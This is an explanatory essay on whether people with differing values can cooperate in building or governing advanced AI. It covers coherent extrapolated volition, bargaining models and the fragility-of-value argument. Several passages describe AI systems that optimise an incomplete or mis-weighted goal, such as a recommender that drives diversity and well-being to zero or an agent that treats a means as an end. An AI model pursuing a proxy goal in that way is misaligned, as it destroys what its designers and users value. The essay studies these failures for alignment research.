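# Value Compatibility and Human Cooperation on Advanced AI

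## Why might building advanced AI together depend on people's values?

Several parties may try to build, govern or restrain advanced artificial intelligence together, through anything from a merged laboratory to a treaty between states. An AI that acts for all of them needs a goal, or a way of choosing between goals, and unlike a lone builder, they may want different things. They can give a weak system one task at a time and argue again about the next, but they have less chance to change the goal of a system powerful enough to settle how the world goes for a long time. A member who expects to dislike that goal therefore has reason to stay out or to build a rival.

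### Values, utility functions and alignment

A person's values are what they care about for its own sake, as distinct from their beliefs about facts and the things they want only as a means to something else. If two people both want fewer road deaths but disagree about speed limits, their dispute is factual, and evidence could settle it. But two people may know exactly what a forest would yield as timber and still disagree about cutting it down because only one of them minds losing it, which is a difference in values. Better information may therefore resolve some of what looks like a conflict of values in a joint project, though nobody knows in advance how much.

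Theorists often represent a person's values by a utility function, a rule *u* that gives every outcome a number, so that *u*(A) > *u*(B) whenever the person prefers A to B. Real people fit this model only roughly. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No numbers can satisfy *u*(onions) > *u*(pineapple) > *u*(mushrooms) > *u*(onions), so this person has no utility function over toppings. A friend could still help them, for instance by making sure the pizza is not poisonous.

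Even a consistent set of values is hard to write down. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, imagined a person's utility as a sum of hundreds of terms, one for each drive in human psychology. Someone who programs an AI with ten moral principles has at best made rough copies of ten terms. The AI would ignore the others, and might protect people from harm by restricting their liberty.

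Alignment is the technical work of making an AI pursue the goal its builders intend. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Even if alignment succeeded, people would still have to decide whose goal the AI should pursue. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the 2004 paper at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treated these as separate problems. He thought that choosing a good goal was easier than designing a system that would not wipe out humanity, and that the builders' intentions would make no difference to the outcome until someone solved the technical problem.

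### Restraining AI, building it, and deciding what it will do

People can cooperate on restraining AI, building it, or deciding what it will ultimately do, and agreeing on one does not mean they will agree on the others.

Of the ways to cooperate on advanced AI, restraint requires the least agreement on values. Parties who agree to slow or stop some line of development need to fear the same thing, such as an AI that nobody controls, but can differ about nearly everything else. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a deliberately extreme case. He wrote that if al-Qaeda programmers built a superintelligence without solving alignment, it would cover the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an. If well-meaning university researchers made the same technical mistakes, their AI would cover it with tiny smiling faces. Everyone dies in both cases, so religious and secular people have the same reason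 to prevent either. Restraint does require some agreement about whether the danger is real and how near it is, as well as a way to check that others comply. Values also affect how much people lose from a pause, which is harder on a patient who hopes for an AI-designed cure, or on a firm in the lead, than on someone who wanted neither the cure nor the profits.

To build an AI together, the members of a project must agree on which design to use, what safety tests it has to pass, and who may operate it. They can postpone the question of ultimate purpose if the first system has a narrow job. Arbital recommends first building an AI that carries out limited tasks and gets the world out of immediate danger, then building a second with a more ambitious goal that everyone in the project has agreed on beforehand. However, whoever controls the first system once the danger has passed might be able to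 set the second system's goal alone, so members with different final aims have reason to demand guarantees before they contribute.

Deciding what a superintelligence will ultimately do is the most demanding of the three. Its goal could affect everything anyone values, and a mistake might be permanent. If strong optimisation turns small differences in values into large losses, as some argue, even near-agreement might not be enough. People would have to share values very closely or find a procedure they could all accept despite their differences. The best-known attempt at such a procedure is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV).

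### Coherent extrapolated volition

CEV came out of research on "friendly AI", Yudkowsky's name for superintelligent AI that reliably serves human values. The Singularity Institute's nearly book-length *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) set out the theory. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard argued that the institute had made a fundamental error by failing to recognise the importance of the political process in creating safe AI (quoted in Yudkowsky's 2003 email *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*).

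A year later, Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should begin by working out what humanity's extrapolated values agree on. He started from the gap between what people ask for and what they want. In his example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so in one clear sense he wants box B. Yudkowsky called this Fred's volition. Extrapolation means inferring a person's volition from what they are like now, and Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), would do this for everyone alive.

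Under the proposal, the AI would infer what people would want if they knew more, as Fred would after looking into the boxes, and if they thought faster, so that they noticed better means and better arguments. It would also model them as more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and tells himself that Steve is a danger to others, when in truth he hates him. If a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, then killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. The AI would also model people as having "grown up farther together", in contact with one another, because people form their views in the company of others. These extrapolated people would decide which of their desires should count, and could rewrite the whole procedure.

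The remaining conditions deal with disagreement. The AI acts where the extrapolations converge and where wishes "cohere rather than interfere". Wishes cohere when many people strongly agree and no strong disagreement offsets that agreement. This differs from a majority vote because a weak, confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, settled preference held by 10%. A wish also counts for less if its extrapolation is unpredictable (Yudkowsky's "spread"), if it contradicts itself ("muddle"), or if the person's present self would hardly understand it ("distance"). Where humanity's course depends on decisions people have not yet made, the AI should leave the options open and wait.

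Preventing something can require less agreement than bringing it about. Yudkowsky gave the example of an 80% probability that our remote future selves would attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody now could follow. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Arbital applies the same rule to a case where people coherently want not to be killed by a hostile AI but disagree about pizza toppings. An AI acting on their wishes should protect them and leave the toppings alone. If humanity's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate at all, Yudkowsky wanted the attempt to "fail visibly and safely".

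Yudkowsky revised this part within two days and left both versions in the text. He had come to see CEV as an "initial dynamic", a first procedure for finding out what procedure people want. He feared that if this first step required compromise even over the rules for making rules, humanity might never escape a poor starting point. He therefore moved the rules on coherence to a list of optional features for the first procedure. Descriptions of CEV as acting only on near-unanimity omit this revision.

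Yudkowsky also had the political aim of not giving people now alive a motive to fight over the AI's starting goal. He returned to the al-Qaeda programmers, now supposing them to be competent, cautious and afraid of their own errors, and asked what they would advise an atheist American Jew who was writing a superintelligence. Telling him to implement the Qur'an would be useless, since he would never do it. They would do better to tell him to distrust his present self, extrapolate a wiser one, and include the whole world, because he would refuse to include only Islam. The American would give them the same advice. This argument can persuade only people who already doubt themselves. It would not sway a man who simply wants to own the world, and Yudkowsky excluded such people by assumption. Even for the careful projects that remained, he admitted that he did not know whether they would have anything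 to fight over.

Including everyone also doesn't guarantee a result that everyone can live with. Yudkowsky saw "a real possibility" that 80% of humanity would form a coherent bloc and vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He declined to add a bill of rights because he thought it would replace humanity's judgement with the programmers'. He left room only for a "Last Judge" who could look at the outcome and switch the system off.

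A small minority may need protection, but it can also threaten everyone else. Arbital suggests that strength of feeling would protect animals under CEV, since a few people care intensely about cruelty and most gain little from it. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted Thomas Cederborg's objection to one way of weighting strength of feeling, in which participants bargain and, if they fail to agree, one of them is picked at random as dictator. Suppose 1% of people truly prefer to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Even if every other possible dictator would give an ordinary person heaven, that person's expected outcome without a deal is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01, slightly worse than nothing. The 1% can then demand all the resources in return for doing no harm. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should bargain from that baseline, and added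 that present-day humans probably shouldn't try to implement CEV anyway.

### An exchange on LessWrong

Yudkowsky later wrote at length about ethics on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. In "The Bedrock of Morality: Arbitrary?", an August 2008 post, he imagined Pebblesorters, creatures who care only about sorting pebbles into prime-numbered heaps. In his view, they do what is "p-right" and humans do what is right, and because these are different subjects, neither group is mistaken about the other's. He treated human morality as something humans share.

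A commenter called lmm applied this reasoning to individuals. If "good" refers to something different for each person, lmm said, two people cannot meaningfully argue about whether an act is good. There would then be little point in hoping to build a friendly AI together, because an AI that is friendly by lmm's standard would probably not be friendly by Yudkowsky's. Another commenter, wedrifid, disagreed, saying that cooperation does not require identical values and that even agents with "actively opposed values" can cooperate and create an AI friendly to both, "so long as the opposition is not perfect in all regards". When lmm objected that a sufficiently powerful AI with slightly wrong values would be a catastrophe, wedrifid made two separate arguments.

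One reply is that the AI's world should be compared with the world in which nobody releases it. wedrifid imagined choosing whether to release or destroy an AI built to the values of another forum member, gwern, whose values were similar to wedrifid's but not the same. wedrifid would release it, expecting to live for millions of years in a universe used mostly in agreeable ways, when the likely alternative was extinction. This reply depends on how bad the alternative is, since someone who expects a decent future without the AI would reject goals that wedrifid would accept. The example also involves two regulars of one small forum, so it is weak evidence about people who differ as much as a theocrat and an atheist.

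The other argument, about bargaining, is that if two parties can build an AI together, and each can stop the other from building one alone, they should settle on a compromise that both prefer to failure. An AI that wants only paperclips could reach such a deal with one that wants only staples, but an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible could not reach one with an AI that wants as few as possible. The argument depends largely on the power to block, since a party that can safely go ahead alone has far less reason to share.

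The no-deal outcome, *d*, is what each party expects if the project fails. A deal is possible when some achievable outcome *x* satisfies *uᵢ*(*x*) > *uᵢ*(*d*) for every party *i*, and values that meet this condition are compatible in a basic sense. The two paperclip agents have *u₂* = −*u₁*, so anything that raises one agent's utility lowers the other's, and no such *x* exists. This makes wedrifid's condition necessary but not sufficient, because two parties whose interests overlap a little may still have no achievable outcome that both prefer to *d*.

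### Are shared values necessary?

Some people hold that a joint project needs shared values and that humans have them beneath their disagreements. Yudkowsky leaned this way in 2004, when he guessed that most people want to be better than they are and that this wish is found in every culture, though he called his intuitive grounds for it "worthless reasoning". In his later dialogue *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, Sally and Bob notice that neither can inspect the standard behind their own use of "right", so they may be wrong to think they mean the same thing. They decide to talk as if they do until someone proves otherwise. This is a sensible rule for conversation, but it isn't evidence that their standards match.

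Others agree that shared values are necessary but doubt that people have them. Under the post about the Pebblesorters, a commenter called TheOtherDave questioned whether all humans mean the same thing by "morality", and pointed out that if they don't, someone will have to reconcile several equally valid moralities. Other forum contributors have argued that hostility to equal rights for women or gay people is often a value in its own right, and doesn't rest on a factual error that more knowledge could correct. On this view, CEV would produce only a few uncontroversial goods, such as better health, or nothing of interest. People who believe this may prefer to build AI with a smaller group that shares their values, which gives everyone outside the group a reason to resist.

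The remaining answer is that people can cooperate without shared values by striking a bargain or agreeing on a rule. wedrifid's reply relies on bargains. Arbital argues for rules with the example of two scientists, one of whom believes that an electron weighs 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams and the other 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴. Neither would let the other program a figure into an AI, and a compromise of 9.1 × 10⁻³¹ would satisfy neither. They could still agree to have the AI find the answer by sound statistical reasoning. The analogy is limited because the electron has one mass, while different people's extrapolated values may well give different answers, as Arbital concedes. Agreement is easier before anyone has seen the result, so Arbital also calls for the parties to set up commitments or checks and balances now to bind whoever ends up running the AI.

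## What does it mean for people's values to be compatible?

People use "compatible values" to mean anything from complete agreement to something just short of total opposition. Five senses matter for a joint project. From strictest to weakest, they are identical values, identical extrapolated values, some overlap between extrapolated values, an achievable outcome that everyone prefers to no deal, and values that are not perfectly opposed.

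One example can show how they differ. Two parties, A and B, have to divide all the resources humanity will ever control. If they don't agree, they race. The race has a 40% chance of ending in a catastrophe, worth 0 to both, and each party has a 30% chance of taking everything, worth 1 to the winner. Losing is worth 0 unless the parties care about each other's projects. If neither cares about the other's, each expects 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 without a deal.

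### Identical, extrapolated and overlapping values

A and B have identical values if they rank every outcome, and every gamble between outcomes, in the same order. Neither minds who wins the race, because the winner will do what the loser wanted. The race is worth 0.6 to each of them, because that is the chance that anyone wins, and a joint project that avoids the catastrophe is worth 1. They could let either party run the AI without asking for guarantees. Hardly any two people meet this standard, and even one person's values may not stay the same over a week. Nardo (2025), in *Stratified Utopia*, an essay on dividing the cosmos between different values, describes wanting both to party at the weekend and to maximise total wellbeing, which no single outcome fully satisfies.

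In the next sense, people's values are compatible if their extrapolated values are the same, even if they disagree now. One participant in a LessWrong argument about CEV stated this formally as the claim that there is a unique X such that CEV(P) = X for every living person P. Project members who believed this could extrapolate any one of themselves and expect the right answer for everyone. Another participant proposed extrapolating only the AI's builders because that would be safer, and expected the result to respect everybody. The reply was that if the builders' extrapolated values match humanity's, leaving out the rest of humanity adds no safety, so anyone who feels safer that way must expect the two to differ. That is mostly right, though modeling ten people might also go wrong less often than modeling eight billion. Whether reflection brings people's values together is a separate and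 largely empirical question.

The weaker claim in the same argument was that extrapolated values overlap. If CEV(P) is the set of things that P's extrapolated self wants, the overlap is

Y = ⋂ CEV(P), taken over all living people P,

and the claim is that Y is not empty. The AI would pursue whatever is in Y and interfere as little as possible with everything else. Adding a person can remove items from Y but can never add one, so the overlap tends to shrink as a project admits more people.

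A sceptic in the thread objected that this would leave the AI almost nothing to do, and expected the first team able to build one to prefer a larger set of values shared by fewer people.

A and B might race even though their values partly overlap. Suppose they agree on how to use a tenth of the resources, say to end disease, but want different things from the rest. Each has a 0.3 chance of winning the race, and whoever wins will end disease. Racing therefore gives each of them an expected value of 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.33. An AI that ends disease and leaves everything else unused gives each of them only 0.1, so both would rather race. If the AI also split the other nine tenths equally, each would get 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55, but they would have to bargain for that split because it isn't part of the overlap in their values.

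The defender replied that no informed person would want all life on Earth obliterated, and that an AI that prevented this and otherwise kept out of the way would already have done excellent work. If the AI only rules out the catastrophe, and A and B then compete on even terms, each expects 0.5 instead of 0.3. So an overlap of just one item can be worth a lot if everyone stands to lose that item.

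An AI that needs everyone's consent to act also would not stop a majority from killing a minority, because the majority would not consent. Requiring much less than unanimity would again risk a large bloc turning on everyone else, while requiring nearly everyone's consent would let a few people who think death is good for us keep the AI from curing ageing. An AI that mostly abstains from acting may also leave somebody else free to build one that doesn't.

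### A deal that everyone prefers

People can prefer a deal to no deal without wanting any of the same things. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) argues that when agents with different values compete for power, each may expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for everything. In an example from *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by the research group Forethought, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about preventing litter, so Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both think the world is better for it. In the same way, a project can build an AI that pursues a compromise none of its members would have chosen alone, though the members still need a way to choose between possible compromises.

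How much A and B can gain from a deal depends on the shape of their values. If their values are linear, each party's utility equals its share of the resources, so an equal split gives each 0.5. Each expects 0.3 from the race, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than 30%. Together they expect 0.6 from the race and 1 from a deal, and the difference of 0.4 equals the chance of catastrophe. If the race were safe, each would expect 0.5 from it, and an equal split would offer them nothing more. This agrees with Forethought's view that trade is unlikely to help much when the prevailing values are linear and give the far future full weight.

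Linear parties can still gain if one use of the resources serves both of them. Forethought calls this a "hybrid good" and imagines a society of beings who are both blissful and wise, built by one group that cares only about bliss and another that cares mainly about wisdom. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* uses "consensium" for something everyone values no matter who provides it. Suppose A and B each hold half the resources, and each values resources spent on consensium 0.7 times as much as resources spent on its own favourite project. If both spend privately, each gets 0.5. If both spend on consensium, each gets 0.7. They need an agreement to get this gain, even though both value consensium, because a party that switched alone would get only 0.35 from its half instead of 0.5.

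The gains are much larger when values are satiable. If A needs only 1% of the resources, A can take that and leave B the rest, which gives A a payoff of 1 and B a payoff of 0.99. Even if the race carried no risk of catastrophe and B had a 98% chance of winning it, B would do better by conceding the 1%.

Nardo gives a similar example in which one side values resources near Earth 100 times as much as distant ones, and the other side has the opposite preference. If each side gets half of each kind, each scores 50.5 out of a possible 101, but if each gets all of the kind it prefers, each scores 100.

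Many human wants may be satiable. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, offer as a plausible guess, without data, that most people would rather be certain of power over one life, their own, than have a 10% chance of power over ten lives. They also calculate that if the world economy grew 50 to 75 times larger, 5% of output would pay everyone $40,000 a year. But Forethought points out that once very rich people have all they need, they may spend the rest of their wealth on wants that have no limit, such as owning more galaxies. A might then regret having settled for 1%, and a deal that was easy to make early could be hard to make later.

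Dividing resources doesn't work for some pairs of values. Suppose A and B each need 60% of the resources to get anything they care about. An equal split gives both of them 0, and no split satisfies both. They could toss a coin for all the resources, which gives each an expected value of 0.5 and is still better than racing. A hybrid good, which serves both parties at once, would help even more. If 20% of the resources could go to such a good, and each party had another 40% to itself, both would reach 60%.

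### Values that are not perfectly opposed

In the weakest sense, two parties' values are compatible if both rank some pair of outcomes, or gambles, in the same order. This condition, which is wedrifid's, does not guarantee a deal or specify what a project should build.

Linear parties are not perfectly opposed, even though every extra percent for A is a percent less for B, because both prefer an equal split to the catastrophe. For them to be perfectly opposed, each would have to dislike the other's share as much as it likes its own, so that A's utility is A's share minus B's share, and B's is the reverse. The winner of the race would then get 1 and the loser −1, while an equal split and a catastrophe would both be worth 0 to each party. Each would expect 0 from the race, and no deal could help both, because their utilities would sum to zero in every outcome, as with the two paperclip agents.

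If each side dislikes the other's share twice as much as it likes its own, the race is worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × (−2) = −0.3 to each. An equal split is worse, at 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Both would prefer to leave all the resources unused, which is worth 0, and would even prefer a certain catastrophe to the race. Their values are therefore compatible in the basic sense, but the deal they can agree on is to build nothing.

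Some people care about what happens outside their own territory. A LessWrong commenter, replying to the idea of giving each group its own region, wrote that someone who wants above all that nobody be tortured should not accept a world in which torturers have a region to themselves. Dividing the world this way works best for people who care only about what happens in their own region.

### Why values alone do not settle it

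Whether A and B are compatible depends on their values, what they can achieve, and what happens without a deal. If their values are linear, they gain from an equal split only if the race is dangerous. If each needs 60%, they can make a deal only if the loser of the coin toss can be trusted to hand everything over. Forethought thinks that superintelligence could make contracts unbreakable, which would make such deals achievable without changing anybody's values.

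Whether people's values are compatible also depends on how much there is to divide. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, an essay on how AI might change rivals' incentives, starts with two actors who divide a fixed stock of resources, so each can gain only at the other's expense. It then supposes that the stock grows and that utility is logarithmic, so each doubling of an actor's resources adds the same amount of utility.

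Suppose each actor starts with half the stock and can either accept half of the larger stock or try to grab 90% of it, keeping only its original holding if the attempt fails. If the stock grows by 50%, the grab is worth trying even at a 59% risk of failure. If the stock grows a thousandfold, an 8% risk is enough to make the grab not worth trying, because the actor has much more to lose. According to the essay, this won't reassure people who value power over others for its own sake. The growth also discourages a grab only if the actors foresee it before they decide.

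The no-deal outcome can also change. If A becomes the favourite, with an 80% chance of winning against B's 10%, linear values still allow a deal, but only one that gives A between 80% and 90%. One party may also deliberately make the no-deal outcome worse for the other. In another of Forethought's examples, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice threatens to mistreat many animals unless Bob hands over resources. Bob may well prefer handing them over to seeing the threat carried out. Their values are then compatible by the basic definition, yet Bob would be better off if Alice had never existed. A project that wants its members to be glad they joined therefore needs a no-deal outcome that doesn't include threats.

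### Similar values can conflict

Two claimants to a throne have similar values in that both want to be king, but their utility functions are opposed because each wants a different person to reign. Two courtiers who both want the same claimant crowned have the same utility function, at least on this question. A test that counts the words two people's wishes have in common would not distinguish the claimants from the courtiers.

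Forethought describes a moral version of this. Annie and Bob both think spiritual worship is very important, but they worship different deities. Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie's values seem closer to Bob's than to Claudia's, but she probably has more to gain from a deal with Claudia, because nobody can worship both deities at once and worship may not need the things Claudia wants to protect. If Annie and Bob worshipped the same deity, they would have no conflict. So compatibility does not always increase with similarity. A and B could each get 1 if their values were identical and 0.5 if they had rival uses for the same resources. If one of them needed very little, one could get 1 and the other 0.99.

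Differences in values help only if the parties don't mind what the others do. Claudia and Annie would be in conflict if Annie's temple had to stand in Claudia's last forest, or if Claudia thought worship was immoral.

Status seems to be the purest case of conflict between people who want the same thing, since not everyone can rank first. Nardo counts it as a threat to a peaceful division of the cosmos but thinks it might be manageable. People show off with expensive things more than with large ones, so they may compete for scarce land near Earth and ignore the cheap galaxies. They also have a reason to agree on limits, because a contest that leaves everyone's rank unchanged wastes whatever they spent on it. And there is usually more than one way to rank people, so a chess champion and a champion rower can each come first by the standard they care about.

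### Conflicts of value, interest and belief

The rival claimants have a conflict of interest because each wants something for themselves that they can't both have, though they may agree completely about what makes a good king. In a conflict of value, people disagree about which outcome is better in itself, regardless of who benefits. In a conflict of belief, such as the dispute over speed limits, people want the same outcome but disagree about how to achieve it.

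Two thought experiments help distinguish conflicts of belief, interest and value. If both people knew all the relevant facts, a pure conflict of belief would end. If two people with a conflict of interest swapped positions and prospects, they would also swap demands. A conflict of value would remain after both changes, because someone who thinks a forest should be preserved for its own sake will think so whether or not they own it.

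A utility function doesn't separate values from interests, since it records only how much a party wants each outcome. Beliefs affect compatibility because they determine what each party expects to happen without a deal. Suppose A and B have linear values, and each is convinced that it has a 60% chance of winning the race, with 30% for its rival and 10% for catastrophe. Each will then refuse any share below 60%, and they can't both get that much. Their values are the same as in the earlier example, where they agreed to split everything. If good evidence persuaded them both that the true chances were 30%, 30% and 40%, they could make a deal. For a joint project, shared research into how dangerous a race would be may therefore help as much as discussing values. Differences of belief can occasionally help too, as when investors trade because they expect different things.

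Real disputes often mix conflicts of value with conflicts of belief. Some religious people want to convert others by force. One believer may want this because God commands it, and care about obedience for its own sake. Another may want to save people from hell, and would stop if they learned there was no hell. Both would support the same law and might give the same answer in a survey, but only the second has a conflict of belief with an atheist who also wants everyone to be spared eternal suffering.

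Agreement can be mixed in the same way. People with very different ideas of a good life nearly all want health, but Forethought points out that many want it only as a means to something else. One party may think that only pleasure matters and another that people should get whatever they want, but both may agree to fund hospitals today because sick people usually get little pleasure and little of what they want.

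## Would a very powerful AI turn small differences in values into large losses?

People who agree to fund hospitals for different reasons might disagree about what to do with a galaxy. A very powerful AI could fill it with simple minds that feel constant pleasure and want nothing else. That would delight someone who cares only about pleasure, but might leave very little for someone who thinks people should get whatever they want. Some writers on AI fear that such cases are typical. They think small differences in values become large losses under strong optimisation, which means pursuing a goal with enough power to reach outcomes far outside ordinary experience. If they are right, the members of a joint project would need nearly identical values before any of them could safely let an AI pursue another member's goal.

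### The case for near-identical values

In his January 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that a future without goals inherited in detail from human morality "will contain almost nothing of worth". He imagines minds that have nearly all human values but lack one. A mind without boredom might find the single best experience and replay it forever. One that valued good feelings but not their connection to reality might feel that it had found love or helped a friend without doing either. One that placed no value on conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky isn't sure that this is possible. He claims that more than one such omission would be fatal, but not that every one would be. LessWrong's entry on *Complexity of value* compares this to dialling nine of a phone number's ten digits correctly, which doesn't connect you to someone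 90% similar to your friend.

Intelligence alone would not give an AI the missing taste for novelty. Yudkowsky thinks the human taste for it is a product of our particular evolution. Most agents that maximise something would explore alternatives only while this was useful, then repeat the best one they had found, and they would not see this as a mistake.

These examples don't show that small differences matter in general. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) says the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument that they do comes from work on Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Two goals may be correlated across the outcomes people normally choose between, but not across the much larger set that a powerful AI searches. The outcome that scores highest on one goal would then be no better by the other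 than one picked at random, and most random arrangements of matter are worth nothing to anyone. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. The lines share a track for several stations, so it doesn't matter which train you take, but then they run to opposite ends of the map.

A lot depends on what "slightly different" means. Suppose two people score every possible outcome from 0 to 1, and their scores for the same outcome never differ by more than 0.01. Let *x* be the achievable outcome that the first person likes best and *y* the one that the second likes best. Then

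*u₂*(*x*) ≥ *u₁*(*x*) − 0.01 ≥ *u₁*(*y*) − 0.01 ≥ *u₂*(*y*) − 0.02.

If an AI serves only the first person, the second therefore loses at most 0.02, however powerful the AI is. For the loss to be large, the two people must score some outcomes very differently. This can happen if they agree about familiar outcomes but disagree about strange ones, or if a small change in the description of a goal changes the scores a lot. So people can't infer how much they could lose from the fact that they agree about everyday cases.

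### What the formal results assume

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a version of the fragility claim in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the AI can increase one attribute only by reducing another. The AI's goal includes only some of the attributes, and the AI pursues that goal until it can make no further progress.

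Their example is an online content recommender. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose that none can fall below zero, and that the system starts with revenue and quality at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, for a total of 16. The designers tell it to maximise revenue and quality, which are easier to measure. If it shifts resources evenly, the total first rises to 20, when all four attributes stand at 5, so for a while the designers would have good reason to think that the system was working. The total then falls to about 14, with revenue and quality at 7.1 and the other two at zero.

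The loss in this example is limited because nothing can fall below zero. Under the theorem, the loss can be arbitrarily large if two conditions hold. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or bad on balance, as happens when extra amounts of each attribute matter less and less. Second, at least one attribute missing from the goal must be able to fall far enough. The designers can't prevent this loss by choosing more carefully which attributes to include if they still leave one out and never intervene.

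The theorem doesn't cover people who care about the same things in different proportions. Suppose the recommender's goal includes all four attributes but gives revenue and quality twice as much weight as the others. It would then settle at about 6.3 each for revenue and quality and 3.2 each for the others, a total of about 19, which is only 5% below the best possible. The model also has only one person, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave combining several people's preferences to future work. For a joint project, the result is a warning against giving an AI a goal that omits something a member cares about, but it doesn't show that members who weigh their concerns differently would ruin the future for each other.

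A small error in weights can still cause a large loss if it makes an AI treat a means as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an AI that has to pass through an intermediate state to reach its real goal. Reaching the goal gives a large reward but commits the AI to a very long time in an ordinary state afterwards. If the AI's instructions give the intermediate state even a twentieth of the goal's reward, it does best by staying there for good, because that is more than it could average by pursuing the goal. Similarly, two members of a project might both support economic growth, one purely as a means and the other partly for its own sake, and notice no disagreement until an AI pursued growth without end.

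*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calculates the minimum information about the designer's preferences that a fixed goal must contain for a highly capable AI to pursue it safely. The minimum is the product of two quantities. The first grows with the information needed to specify one safe outcome. The second is roughly the number of safe outcomes the AI must be given, since it will find that it can't reach most of them. For an AI that maintains a power grid's software, the paper suggests that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that the AI might need millions or billions of outcomes. In this model, the danger comes from an AI that is very good at achieving the wrong thing, while one that acted at random would do little harm.

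Their theorem assumes that learning how good one outcome is gives no information about any other. They also prove a version in which outcomes fall into known clusters, but learning about one cluster still reveals nothing about the next. People can usually infer some of a person's values from others. Anyone who learns that a friend hates being burned can guess that the friend would also hate being boiled. Two people also start with a great deal in common, because they share a biology and often a culture. The result is therefore stronger evidence about goals that engineers write or train into a machine than about how one person would fare under another's values.

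### Does the argument also apply to people?

Carlsmith asks why the fragility argument should count only against AIs. He takes several premises from Yudkowsky's work: intelligent agents tend to seek power; something will optimise the future very hard; optimising that hard for a slightly wrong goal loses nearly everything of value; and there are no moral facts to correct an agent whose reflection goes astray, in the way that reality corrects a false belief. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody can safely hand the future to an AI whose goals are even slightly off. Carlsmith then applies the same argument to other humans.

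Carlsmith begins with Yudkowsky's examples. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endless repetition of the best experience, or with life in a machine that supplies perfect illusions. If they still thought so after reflection, they would destroy nearly all value by Yudkowsky's standard. Carlsmith then considers classical utilitarians, who want the greatest possible balance of happiness over suffering, and negative utilitarians, who want only to reduce suffering. The two groups think in similar ways and often belong to the same communities, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians would empty it. Even classical utilitarians might split into factions with slightly different ideas of the best possible pleasure, and each would regard the others' universe as wasted.

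Reflection might not save them. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects the first AIs to have many conflicting drives, and their final goals to depend on exactly how they resolve those conflicts. Carlsmith thinks this describes people too. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), the economist Robin Hanson paraphrases a premise of Yudkowsky and Soares's book of that year in a way that covers both people and AIs. On his wording, knowing that natural selection or training produced a mind tells you little about what it will want in conditions unlike those that shaped it. Many human wants are also selfish. Bob wants good things for himself and Sally wants them for herself, and more thought may not change that.

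Someone who accepted all of this would trust only their present self with great power. They couldn't trust other people or even their future self, whose values might change a little after reading a book or falling in love. Carlsmith doesn't believe this conclusion, and he says that Yudkowsky doesn't either. He argues that the premises lead to it unless somebody rejects one or adds another, such as the claim that people's values converge on reflection, which he calls convenient and so far undefended. He thinks that "tons of humans would do way better-than-paperclips" if they ruled the universe.

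His example of classical and negative utilitarians is more convincing than his example of rival ideas of bliss. Classical and negative utilitarians give opposite scores to an empty universe and a blissful one, so their similar habits of thought don't protect them from large losses. But a utilitarian who thinks another faction's favourite pleasure is 99% as good as their own loses only 1% if that faction wins. To lose nearly everything, they would have to think that pleasure of slightly the wrong kind is almost worthless, which few people seem to believe.

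Katja Grace, an AI researcher whom Carlsmith quotes, writes that machine-learning systems trained on photographs of faces almost never leave out the nose, even though human faces could be called fragile, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. Yudkowsky's examples each remove one whole value, and an AI that learns values from people may rarely make that kind of mistake.

However, face generators are designed to produce typical faces, and a system that searches for the most face-like image possible may behave differently. Marklund and colleagues cite work by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune in which neural networks gave confident labels to images that people couldn't recognise. Grace's reply is therefore more reassuring about an AI that imitates what people do than about one that maximises a learned goal.

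### Would one bad ruler's future be tolerable?

A 2026 debate on LessWrong applied the argument to a single human ruler. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, a post from that spring, uses "CEV" to mean what one person would want after gaining knowledge, wisdom and freedom from outside pressure, although the original proposal combines everybody's wishes. The post accepts that people's values may diverge radically on reflection. It claims only that even a ruthless dictator's extrapolated values would probably produce a good future compared with an empty universe, or with one run on the extrapolated values of an animal or a current chatbot.

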